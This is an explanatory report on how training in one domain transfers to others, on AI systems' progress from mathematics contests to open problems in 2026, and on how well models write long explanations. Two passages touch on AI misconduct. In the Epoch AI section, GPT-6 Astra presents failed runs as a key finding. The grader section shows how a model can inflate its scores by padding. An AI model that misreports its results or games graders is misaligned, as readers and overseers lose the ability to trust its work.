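Programming scores can also rise after mathematics training partly because the model writes its answers differently. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained two Qwen3 base models on 5,000 mathematics problems. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, the model with 4 billion weights rose from 58.5 to 82.9 and the one with 8 billion rose from 32.9 to 87.2. The larger model is unlikely to have been worse at programming before the training, so its low first score probably reflects how it wrote its answers.

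Better formatting doesn't explain all the gains. Yin and colleagues sorted the smaller model's errors on MATH500 into faulty reasoning and sound reasoning in the wrong format. Training cut reasoning errors from 26.6% to 19.6% and format errors from 1.8% to 0.6%. They checked only mathematics. For other subjects, the best evidence of real transfer comes from tests on which the base model already did reasonably well. Cheng and colleagues also found gains on GPQA and LiveCodeBench, of 5 and 6 points, compared with 15 and 11 in the earlier experiment.

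A model tuned as an assistant should make a cleaner test, because it has already learned to answer in the expected form. Cheng and colleagues gave the same reinforcement learning to one such model, Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. It then did worse on 10 of 14 tests outside mathematics, mostly by a few points. But its AIME24 score rose only from 25.9 to 28.4, so there was little improvement in mathematics to transfer.

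Answer format also matters for the losses under imitation. HaluEval questions take a yes or no answer, so guessing should score about 50, yet the imitation models in the controlled experiment scored 2.3 and 3.3. Scores that low mean the marker found hardly any valid answers, so they are weak evidence of the models' judgement.

Huan and colleagues tested the finished version of Qwen3-14B with and without reasoning text. It scored 90.5 on IFEval without reasoning text and 42.9 with it, almost the same as the model trained to imitate reasoning text, which scored 42.3. Much of the apparent forgetting could therefore come from answering with reasoning text, or from how the test scores those answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained to imitate solutions without reasoning text also fell, to 41.4.

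### Why learning from its own answers disturbs a model less

Training a model to imitate examples changes it most where the examples differ most from what it would have written. If the model gives the next token in an example a probability p, training raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − p, so a token with a probability of 1% gets 99 times the push of a token with a probability of 99%. Solutions written by another model contain many words that the model being trained would rarely choose, and training makes all of them more likely, whether or not they help to solve the problem.

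In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce an answer before training can reward it. Suppose only one answer earns the reward and the model gives it with probability p. In the simplest version of the method, the average push toward that answer is p × (1 − p). If p is 1%, the push is 0.0099, a hundredth of the push under imitation. Common versions rescale the rewards, which narrows the difference but doesn't remove it. The updates therefore mostly strengthen what the model already does fairly often.

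Cheng and colleagues worked out what this implies for transfer, using a simplified mathematical model that first picks a method and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning removes the methods that fail on the training problems and keeps the model's relative preferences among the rest. If S is the set of methods that training favours and M is the set that works on a new task, then

chance of picking a working method after training = P(S and M) / P(S)

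where P is the share of the time that the base model would have used those methods on the new task.

In a hypothetical example, a base model uses method A 50% of the time, B and C 20% each, and D 10%. Only B and D solve the training problems. After reinforcement learning, the model uses B two thirds of the time and D one third. After imitating a teacher that always uses D, it uses only D. On a related task that only B can solve, reinforcement learning raises the chance of success from 20% to 67%, while imitation lowers it to zero. If only C can solve the related task, both kinds of training lower the chance to zero. Reinforcement learning can therefore cause forgetting too, and the outcome depends on which methods the two tasks share.

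Real models show part of this pattern. Across 240 questions, the average number of different methods in a set of answers fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after reinforcement learning. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a method that did not appear in any of 16 answers from the base model. These methods may have been new, or the base model may have used them rarely.

The theory also predicts that imitation does less harm when the teacher resembles the student. Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma imitated the same solutions from a larger Qwen model. Gemma got worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics, while Qwen3-14B-Base got worse on ten and better on four. This fits the prediction, although Gemma also had more existing skills to lose because it was already a finished assistant.

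Huan and colleagues measured the disturbance directly with KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every next token the same probability. On IFEval prompts, the trained model's divergence from the base model was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after imitation without reasoning text. They also measured how far the network's internal states had moved, but this shift does not explain the losses. On the non-reasoning tests, it was almost the same after reinforcement learning (36.9) as after imitation of reasoning text (38.2), but the average scores were 53.2 and 21.1 respectively.

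One of their examples shows the disturbance. The prompt was for a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets, with an instruction to repeat the request word for word first. The model trained with reinforcement learning repeated the request and wrote the email, but left out the brackets. The model trained by imitation started by writing out its reasoning about the request, repeated itself for more than 3,000 tokens and never wrote the email.

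### Long reasoning as a habit that transfers

Imitation can also help other skills, depending on what the model imitates. In *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared five ways of training on mathematics. Imitating short solutions lowered scores on six of eight general reasoning tests. (The paper's text gives seven for one model and eight for another, but its table shows six for each.) Further pretraining on mathematical text raised scores on six of the eight tests for one model and four for another.

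By contrast, LIMO improved on all six general tests the researchers gave it after training on only 817 mathematics problems with long, self-checking solutions. Its score on a set of logic puzzles rose from 26.4 to 44.5. Its answers also became much longer, growing from about 410 to 2,300 tokens on another logic test.

To see whether the length mattered, Zhou, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten the solutions in the training data of a similar model, s1.1. Training on the long solutions raised the score on the logic puzzles from 26.4 to 37.0, while training on the short ones lowered it to 21.1. Both sets of solutions answered the same questions, so the mathematical content can't explain the difference. The training probably transferred the habit of working through a problem at length and checking the steps.

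That habit helps with logic puzzles but can get in the way of following a precise request. LIMO and s1.1 started from the same assistant, which scored 79.1 on IFEval in Huan and colleagues' audit. After training, LIMO scored 75.9 and s1.1 scored 52.8. Since s1.1 learned from only about 1,000 examples, even a small amount of imitation can, but need not, cause a large loss.

### Mathematics and code compete during pretraining

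Many developers add code to pretraining data partly because earlier studies found that it improves reasoning. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* by pretraining models from scratch on a collection of 10 trillion tokens. They removed either code or mathematics and replaced it with more of the remaining data, so that each model trained on the same amount of text.

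Models trained on code were much better at programming, but their mathematics scores were 14% lower on average, in relative terms. The drop was largest on hard problems and close to zero on school-level ones. Training on mathematical text raised competitive programming scores by 37% on one test and 11% on another, but lowered scores by 17% on a test of predicting what a program does.

Because the total amount of training text was fixed, adding code meant removing other text that was more useful for mathematics. The results therefore don't mean that code damages mathematical ability. The conflict with earlier studies may come from different definitions of code. Zhao and colleagues removed only standalone programs and kept text that mixes code with explanations, which earlier studies had often counted as code. They think this mixed text accounts for much of the benefit those studies reported.

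They also replaced some of the mathematical text with examples that were more structured and showed the intermediate steps. Mathematics scores rose by 18% on average, while programming scores fell by only about 1%. As with the long solutions in LIMO, how the reasoning is laid out seems to matter as well as the subject.

### Other training can do the same job

Yin and colleagues tested whether mathematics teaches general reasoning better than other tasks do by replacing the mathematics problems with 5,000 ordinary chat requests. A reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, scored the answers without seeing correct solutions. The 4-billion-weight model reached 79.2 on MATH500 after this training and 79.8 after training on mathematics, and its two HumanEval scores were equally close.

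In this experiment, training on mathematics improved conversation less than half as much as training on chat did. On AlpacaEval, where another model judges which of two answers is better, the base model won 4.3% of comparisons, compared with 29.9% after training on mathematics and 61.2% after training on chat. A different judge gave lower figures but the same order. Transfer was stronger in the other direction, with chat training bringing nearly all of the gain in mathematics that mathematics training did. Just 1,000 chat requests brought most of the improvement in mathematics and programming, which suggests that the training mainly brought out abilities the base model already had.

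Games can also work as well as mathematics for training. *GlyphBench* (2026) compares reinforcement learning on 100 games, 100 mathematics problems and 100 programming problems, using the same recipe for each. On 31 other reasoning tasks, training on games led to scores 1.19 points higher than training on mathematics (95% interval 0.38 to 2.02). Games were the better training even for algebra, though not for geometry.

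Training on mathematics barely improved some skills. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), reinforcement learning on logic problems raised accuracy on a logic test to about 97%, while models trained on mathematics or science levelled off at around 30%. The paper suggests that this is because such logic problems are rare in pretraining text. If so, the base model had little relevant ability for mathematics training to bring out.

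In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training on proofs also improved some skills more than others. Models trained to prove theorems with the help of textbooks were then tested on learning from supplied material. Their scores rose by 4.5 points on reasoning with specialist knowledge but only by 1.2 on applying a system of rules. The paper suggests that proof training suits some tasks badly because it mainly rewards valid derivations, while those tasks require following a set procedure and meeting detailed constraints.

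Developers can train a model on several kinds of task together instead of relying on transfer. Yin and colleagues trained one on half mathematics problems and half chat requests, each with its own kind of reward. It scored 81.0 on MATH500 and won 46.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. This matched the mathematics performance of training on mathematics alone and produced much better conversation.

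## Did success in mathematics competitions predict success in research?

The training experiments described so far used small models and short tests. The leading developers' models allow a comparison over a longer period. They mastered competition mathematics in mid-2025 and later succeeded in research, which is harder. About ten months after the competition success, a model settled a well-known open problem, and more than a year passed before models solved the most famous open problems.

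Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school students, get four and a half hours for three problems, and the organisers already know a solution to each. Nobody knows how long a solution to an open problem would be, and often nobody knows whether the statement is true.

### From contest gold to open problems

In July 2025, unreleased models at OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the Olympiad. Litt (2026), a mathematician at the University of Toronto, recalls in *A beginning for mathematics* that two years earlier AI systems could not reliably add two numbers. Yet in January 2026 Litt still put the models then available at "about the level of a contest problem", according to The Algorithmic Bridge. Early that year Scientific American also judged AI to be nowhere near solving major open problems, but both judgements were out of date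 by May.

OpenAI's FrontierScience, a test from December 2025, has separate contest and research sections, though it covers physics, chemistry and biology rather than mathematics. Former olympiad medallists and coaches wrote 100 contest questions, each with a definite answer such as a number or a formula. Scientists wrote 60 research questions that should take at least three to five hours each, and GPT-5 marked the answers against ten-point lists of criteria. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems* gives GPT-5.2's scores as 77% on the contest questions and 25% on the research ones.

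Contest scores still roughly predicted which models would do better at research. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 71% on the contest questions and 18% on the research questions, Grok 4 scored 66% and 16%, and the much older GPT-4o scored 12% and less than 1%. The order was not perfect, since GPT-5 matched GPT-5.2 on the research questions while GPT-5.1, released between them, scored only about 19%. But with 60 questions, that difference is about four answers. The marking may also explain part of the gap between the sections, because a contest answer needs only the right final result, while a research answer has to meet every criterion on a list.

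First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tested AI systems on research mathematics. In a pilot round in February 2026, companies' internal systems did far better than their public models, so the organisers limited the second round to public ones. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports the results from June. Paid experts accepted a proof if a journal would have asked for no more than minor revisions. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five of the ten problems, depending on how strictly the experts judged borderline answers. A system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University solved six or seven. It used the same ChatGPT model, which could consult Claude, Gemini and others when it got stuck. Research scores therefore depend partly on the system built around a model, although a difference of two problems out of ten is small.

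By then the famous results had begun.

| Date | Result | Months after the 2025 Olympiad |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2026 | Erdős unit distance conjecture | 10 |
| Early August 2026 | Ten major problems in mathematics and computer science | 13 |
| 8 September 2026 | Navier–Stokes problem | 14 |
| 6 October 2026 | Full or partial results on hundreds of open problems | 15 |
| 20 November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | 16 |
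| 23 November 2026 | VP ≠ VNP | 16 |

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the unit distance result as the first time a language model resolved a somewhat famous problem. The unit distance conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart in a plane with a given number of points. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) presents a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is a conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spaced.

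VP ≠ VNP is the claim that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of a matrix grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix. Herbst explains in *167 Years, Then a Week* (2026) that computer scientists had regarded the problem since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP, the most famous open question in their field. Anthropic released the first proof, and OpenAI followed with another.

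The lag was therefore ten months to the first well-known problem and 14 to 16 months to the most famous ones. Delays in releasing models don't explain it, because unreleased models produced both the Olympiad scores and the Navier–Stokes proof. People who took the gold medals as a sign that research results would follow were right, but they couldn't have predicted the timing from the scores. According to Williams, even Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

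This is still only one sequence of events in one field, and developers also worked hard on research mathematics in the meantime, so we can't conclude that training on contest problems caused the later results.

A list of famous solutions also leaves out the failures, which a contest score includes. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives figures for OpenAI's October release that allow a rough correction. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 open problems to its model and published results on 372 of them. It classed 63% of these, or about 234, as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs within days, and 14 others needed repairs. The full solutions cover about 6% of the problems posed, which is remarkable for problems that had defeated specialists, but the model made no publishable progress on about nine in ten.

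### How much guidance and computing power the results needed

TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. If every agent ran the whole time, they worked a total of 880,000 hours, or about a century. ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026) relays OpenAI's estimate that the computing cost millions of dollars. The human contribution is in dispute. Two mathematicians working on the same problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, suspect that drafts they had entered into OpenAI's coding tool influenced the model. According to ClawBeat, OpenAI did not explicitly rule out that user data in general had helped improve its models.

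The October results were much cheaper. They took an average of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. One exception was a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis, for which OpenAI did not use its standard procedure. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance most of them needed.

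Some difficult problems need very little human guidance. Goldberg (2026), a computer scientist at Oxford, describes in *Mathematics and AI* solving problems with a single prompt that names the problem, perhaps suggests earlier work to build on, and tells the model to keep trying and check its results. Goldberg had tried some of these problems before without success. Other mathematicians still find they have to supervise the models closely. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes giving a promising argument to two or three other models to find its faults, then reading it critically too.

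The proof of the Riemann hypothesis needed an expert's guidance. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, produced it with the company's model Claude and described the work in a letter, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had the idea of combining two very different methods that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. From there Claude "far outpaced" him. For example, to count primes up to a number X, it proposed applying an existing operation, the theta lift, about √X times in a row. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October, with one of OpenAI's results, and ends on 16 November.

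Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, concludes that current AI could not have found the proof alone. Alpöge's account shows that his guidance mattered, but establishing that it was necessary would require a comparison with Claude working on the problem without him or with a less expert partner. The cost is also unclear because Alpöge did not disclose how much computing power he used, as Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out.

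These differences affect how to interpret the 16-month lag. Part of the progress came from better models, but part came from much larger computing budgets and, for the Riemann hypothesis, from an unusually capable mathematician working closely with a model for months.

### Searching widely and knowing where to look

Research mathematics involves several skills, and models did not master them all at once. In August 2026, a few days after OpenAI announced its ten solved problems, Gowers (2026), a Fields Medallist at Cambridge, noted in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that nearly all the most famous results so far were examples or counterexamples. The model had found an object with some surprising property, rather than proving that every object of some kind behaves in a certain way. Gowers doubted that models have a special talent for finding such objects, because mathematicians have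 to search for things in every kind of proof, such as an intermediate claim that makes the rest work.

He suggested that the pattern came from other strengths, namely wide knowledge and the speed to make many failed attempts. These help with some ways of finding an example, such as trying standard objects one after another or picking one at random. They help less when a mathematician has to repair a failed guess, or leave an object undefined until the proof reveals which properties it needs. Those methods require judgement about whether an approach is making progress, which Gowers calls a "nose". In an earlier case from First Proof that fits this view, a model solved one problem with a strategy that the problem's authors had thought of but found too tedious to carry out.

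An invented example shows why judgement matters more in long proofs. Suppose that every step offers ten plausible moves and only one sequence of moves works. A five-step proof then has 10⁵, or 100,000, possible sequences, and a fast machine can try them all. A 15-step proof has 10¹⁵. A mathematician who can rule out eight of the ten moves at each step has only 2¹⁵, or 32,768, sequences left to try. A machine that works a million times faster than the mathematician but can't rule out any moves would need as long as the mathematician would need to try a billion sequences.

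Gowers's evidence that models lacked this judgement came mainly from his own conversations with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro. It often told him that it had reduced his question to a narrower one, which sounded promising at first, but after five such reductions there was no obvious progress. He suggested that this may be because published proofs leave out the dead ends, so models see few examples of researchers abandoning a bad idea. Another possible reason was that a model that can search so quickly has less need to learn which ideas to drop. He proposed penalising models during training for exploring too many dead ends, which might lead them to solve different problems. If he is right, the weakness comes at least partly from training.

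His observation about counterexamples soon went out of date. Leech and colleagues report that only 78 of the 372 October results (21%) were counterexamples. The Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP are also general theorems. His explanation could still be right, because a model can also find a general proof by searching widely.

Gowers said he would be convinced by a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which used a method unlike anything he had considered and led to a flurry of new work. He also expected such a method to seem natural with hindsight. One candidate is the October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career. She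 found that the proof introduces a completely new construction, which she called "alien craziness", and could not read the paper without AI help. The proof is surprising, but so far its method does not seem natural. Williams considers the proof of the Riemann hypothesis too long and rough to say yet whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

AI is also unevenly useful in everyday mathematical work. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) estimates being about 50% more productive with AI, even though it can often do in minutes what used to take hours. The work includes thinking of theorems, trying to prove them, writing up the results and reorganising them for clarity. AI is good at some of these tasks and "still pretty bad" at others.

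A short calculation shows how much the slow parts matter. If AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI makes the work 1.5 times faster overall and the parts it helps with 20 times faster, f is about 35%. If AI did those parts instantly, f would be a third. On dynomight's estimate, about two thirds of the work therefore takes as long as before, and making AI even faster at the other third would hardly help. The work that AI doesn't speed up includes understanding the result, which dynomight considers a necessary part of doing mathematics even when AI produces the proof quickly.

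## Has long-form explanation kept pace?

A mathematician who gets a correct proof from a model still has to understand it, which takes longer if the model explains it badly. Outside mathematics, the explanation is often the whole product, as in a textbook, a research report or a course. Models can now write far longer texts than they could two years ago, but experts still find much of this writing hard to follow or poorly suited to its readers. The evidence is thinner than for proofs, because no program can mark an explanation right or wrong.

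### Solving a problem and helping people understand it

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest awards in mathematics, objected to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and 24 other medallists, 2026), accepts that models can solve major problems in many fields, but calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

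Solved problems used to be a good proxy for mathematical understanding. When a person solved a famous problem, the solution nearly always contained new ideas, and other mathematicians then discussed and simplified it until a textbook could present it to students. If a model produces the proof and nobody discusses or simplifies it, the solved problem is no longer good evidence that anyone understands more.

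The medallists also complain that companies often rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up, a clear account of the new methods or references to earlier work. The declaration is weak evidence about how well models can explain, because this complaint is about the companies' haste and the same models might write better papers with another month.

Henry Cohn, a mathematician at MIT, writes in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that models are much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions. He says their proofs are often cryptic and poorly motivated, with elaborate calculations and needless complications, and that checking one can be exceptionally unpleasant. This is an expert's impression rather than a measurement. It also partly compares models' first drafts with people's finished papers, because he says human proofs often start out in a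 similar state before their authors work hard to improve them.

People can also be much better at solving than at explaining. Cohn's example is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, a statement about whole numbers. Other mathematicians have not been able to understand the proof fully, so even if it is valid, it has had little of the impact one would hope for.

Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Nguyen argues that standards of understanding have changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen suggests that mathematicians could likewise work through AI proofs collectively. That may well happen, but people would be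 doing the explaining, so it wouldn't show that models explain mathematics as well as they solve problems.

### Six parts of an explanation

An explanation can succeed in one respect and fail in another. One example is a discovery that Gowers (2026) recalls in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*. At about 11, while trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, he looked at the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have differences of 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers have differences of 12, 18 and 24, which have differences of 6 and 6. He found by experiment that repeatedly taking differences of nth powers always leads to a constant sequence of n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, which is 6 for cubes.

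Suppose a model has to explain this pattern to a child of that age. A judge could assess six things separately:

- **Accuracy:** whether each statement is true. A text that gives the constant as n would be wrong.
- **Coverage:** whether the text includes what the reader needs, such as why the pattern holds as well as the fact that it does.
- **Order:** whether each idea comes after the ones it depends on.
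- **Consistency:** whether the text still agrees with itself thousands of words later, for example by using n for the same thing throughout.
- **Absence of repetition:** whether each passage adds something.
- **Fit to the reader:** whether this particular reader can follow it. A short algebraic proof would suit a student, but Gowers did not yet know how to put the problem into algebra.

Accuracy is the easiest to check automatically, since a program can compare single statements with a source. Checking order and repetition requires the whole text, and checking fit requires knowing who is reading. Cohn adds that, however good an explanation is, readers gain a deep understanding only by questioning the ideas and rebuilding them for themselves. The best measure of an explanation would therefore be what readers can do after working through it.

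### Longer examples produced longer answers

In 2024, models could write only about 2,000 words in one answer, even when a user requested far more. *LongWriter* (2024) traced this limit to supervised fine-tuning, where the example answers were rarely longer. The researchers built AgentWrite, a system that got existing models to produce long texts by dividing the work into smaller pieces. They added these texts to the fine-tuning examples, and models trained on them could write more than 10,000 words.

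The figures are out of date, but the experiment is still useful as a causal test. *LongWriter* changed the training examples and kept the architecture, and the length limit rose at least fivefold, so the transformer's design can't have caused the 2,000-word limit. The architecture could still cause problems at much greater lengths, and the experiment did not show that the longer answers were good. *LongWriter* lists better long training examples as future work.

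Length is no longer much of an obstacle. Researchers now routinely ask models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, and *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) describes a method for writing stories of up to 100,000 words, one chapter at a time. The model keeps a running record of the story and can look up earlier chapters. Getting a predictable length is a separate problem, and *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) introduces a benchmark that measures how much answer length varies.

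### Counting contradictions

Most tests of consistency over thousands of words use fiction. *Lost in Stories* (2026) presents ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. An automatic checker looks for 19 types of error and pairs each passage with the one it contradicts. The score is

consistency error density = 10,000 × (number of errors) / (number of words)

averaged over the stories. A story of 8,000 words with 12 errors scores 15, and lower is better.

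*ConWriter* (2026) reports that strong models still contradict themselves in long stories, but that some models had a lower error density at 12,000 words than at 3,000. A longer story can have a lower density and still contain more errors. For example, three errors in 3,000 words is a density of 10 per 10,000 words, while six errors in 12,000 words is a density of 5.

Grading becomes less reliable at much greater lengths. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* reports that when a model reads a whole story of 50,000 or 100,000 words, the number of contradictions it finds grows far more slowly than the story's length. If a grader found 10 errors in 10,000 words but only 20 in 100,000, the error rate would fall from 10 to 2 per 10,000 words, and the longer story would look five times as consistent. To avoid this, the researchers had the grader list errors only in roughly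 the last 10,000 words, while checking for conflicts with anything earlier in the story. This makes stories of different lengths easier to compare, but for most types of error it misses contradictions between two earlier chapters.

These results may not carry over to explanations. A novelist has to remember invented facts to keep a story consistent. An explanation that gets its facts right is already consistent about them, because true statements can't contradict one another, but it can still change the meaning of a term or symbol halfway through.

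Counting contradictions also can't detect repetition, and can even reward it. If a 10,000-word text has 10 contradictions, adding 2,500 words that correctly repeat earlier points lowers the rate from 10 to 8 per 10,000 words, though readers would find the longer version worse.

### How model graders can reward length and polish

Research reports are closer to explanation than stories are. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark from November, covers 360 reports that nine systems wrote on 40 tasks in Chinese and English. People compared pairs of reports without knowing which system had written them. An automatic evaluator, which assessed each report in a pair alone and compared the two directly, agreed with people on 69 of 80 pairs (86%), compared with about 50% for guessing.

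The evaluator did less well on 119 revised reports, where it had to recognise how the quality had changed. Its macro-F1, which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases and gives each type of verdict equal weight, was 64.2%, compared with 37.8% for a method that scored each report separately. Macro-F1 and simple agreement aren't directly comparable, but the results suggest that graders may be better at choosing between two different reports than at noticing an improvement in one. That matters for tracking progress because successive models may differ only slightly in how well they explain.

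Scoring reports separately can also favour long ones. Suppose a grader has a list of 20 points, and each paragraph has a 5% chance of covering any given point. A report of 20 paragraphs covers each point with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and scores about 13 out of 20. A report of 60 paragraphs covers each point with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or 95%, and scores about 19, although its paragraphs are no better and the reader has three times as many to read. Unless the grader subtracts marks for padding, a model can raise its score just by writing more.

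Polished prose can mislead a grader because many errors are not visible on the page. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* used a model as a grader, telling it to act as an expert in the subject, mark as strictly as possible and rate answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including coherence, clarity and reading experience. The grader saw only the user's request and the answer. It had no sources for checking unfamiliar claims and could not observe whether a reader got confused, so a smooth but mistaken passage could easily score well.

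It is hard to say how often this happens, because researchers have only recently begun to test graders on long texts at scale. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier tests as fragmented and often small. It adds 640 long research documents with judgements from paid experts. Four models wrote the documents, each completing 40 tasks in four styles of prompt.

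Human judges don't provide one common scale either. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), an analysis of human evaluations of long texts, found that researchers choose different criteria for different kinds of writing. Giving judges a fixed point of comparison can make their scores more consistent. For one task in *HoWToBench* (2026), which employed 36 people with training in writing, models filled in a missing paragraph and judges compared the results with a reference paragraph worth 4 points. The reference makes the scores easier to interpret, but a single paragraph can't show whether a long explanation is coherent.

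### What blind readers preferred

The clearest blind comparison by experts concerns creative writing. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), 28 trained writers compared pairs of excerpts with the same content, one by a person and one by a model. The same writers had produced the human excerpts, but none judged their own work. They preferred the human version 82.7% of the time. After the researchers fine-tuned models on high-quality books, the writers preferred the AI version 62% of the time.

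Fine-tuning leaves the architecture unchanged, so the experts' original preference for human writing may only reflect how developers had trained their assistants to write. It doesn't show that transformers can't write good prose, at least in short excerpts. The study did not test whether the fine-tuned models could organise a long explanation.

The researchers also recruited 131 ordinary readers in the United States and Britain, who preferred the AI versions both before and after fine-tuning. Experts and ordinary readers may have wanted different things from the writing. But a developer who trained a model on the ordinary readers' choices would have had little reason to change the style that experts disliked, and a grader trained on those choices would probably have given that style high scores.

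### Research reports at Epoch AI

Epoch AI tested the leading models on its own work, where employees already had standards for a finished product. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas, including writing short research reports. Each of six models received about as much background as a new employee would and had one attempt at each task, without human help.

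*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would still have rejected or revised the work if an employee had submitted it. The average also covers graphics, data tools and the design of experiments, so it does not measure explanation alone. It leaves out a simple chart-making task that Epoch dropped because Fable 5.1 could usually do it.

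Two of the failures do concern explanation. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to learn from, but its chart was too crowded to communicate its point, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models, which someone who read only the write-up could easily have believed.

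In a later test that included newer models, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees. Anthropic does say that testers found Fable 5.2 communicates more clearly than earlier Fable models, as quoted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but the statement is part of the company's sales pitch and has no figures attached.

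### An accurate but joyless course

Before Fable 5.2 was released in November 2026, Ethan Mollick gave it a much longer explanatory task. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking the model to recreate a literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941, which had about 6,000 pages of reading. He asked for a fun and engaging version that would teach people about poetry without punishing them.

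The website has a piece on each of the 35 major works on Auden's list, with notes drawn from his published criticism. Fable did the research, writing, design and programming, and used other AI agents to criticise the text and check its claims against the sources. Mollick thinks the project would have taken people months. He found no major errors when he checked it himself and with other advanced models.

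But the first version was "accurate and joyless", a 15-week course with tests. When Mollick asked for something beautiful, Fable made a childish game about ringing bells. Its explanations of why a poem's rhythm or wording mattered were confident but didn't take into account what Auden had written about the poems. Fable fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it identified none of them on its own.

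This is one user's experience with one project, and other readers might have liked the first version. Mollick is unsure whether the problems came from a difference in taste, an unclear request or a weakness in the model. An unclear request doesn't explain all the problems, because he had asked for something fun from the start. The quick repairs suggest that Fable could write a more engaging course but did not detect that its first one was dull.

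### Where explanation lags

The clearest weakness is deciding what a particular reader needs. Cohn's complaint about needless calculations, Epoch's crowded chart and Mollick's dull course all involve work that may be correct but serves its readers badly. These are only a few cases, and two are individual opinions. Accuracy looks better in Mollick's trial, but GPT-6 Astra's mistake at Epoch shows that a report can describe real results and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Hardly any good studies measure order and repetition separately, and graders tend to include order in a general mark for coherence.

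It is harder to establish whether long-form explanation has kept pace than whether it is good enough. In mathematics, successive models have been tested on the same kinds of contests. A comparable record for explanation would require blind judges to compare long texts that successive models wrote for the same tasks. The closest evidence is the MIT study of workplace tasks. Workers in that study accepted more of the newer models' answers, but all the answers were short.

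Researchers could also test readers by randomly giving them either a model's explanation or a good textbook chapter, allowing both groups the same amount of time, and setting them new problems a week later. The time limit would expose padding, because people who spent their time on unnecessary passages would have less left for the ideas they needed.

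## Has software design kept pace with passing tests?

Software allows a cleaner comparison than explanation does, because researchers can test a piece of code and also ask the project's maintainers whether they would accept it. Code written by models passes the tests much more often than maintainers would accept it. It is less clear whether that gap is growing.

### Code that works and code that others can change

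Tests check what a program does with particular inputs. Design is how the code is organised, including what each part is responsible for and how many places someone has to edit to make a later change. Two programs can behave identically but differ greatly in how hard they are to extend.

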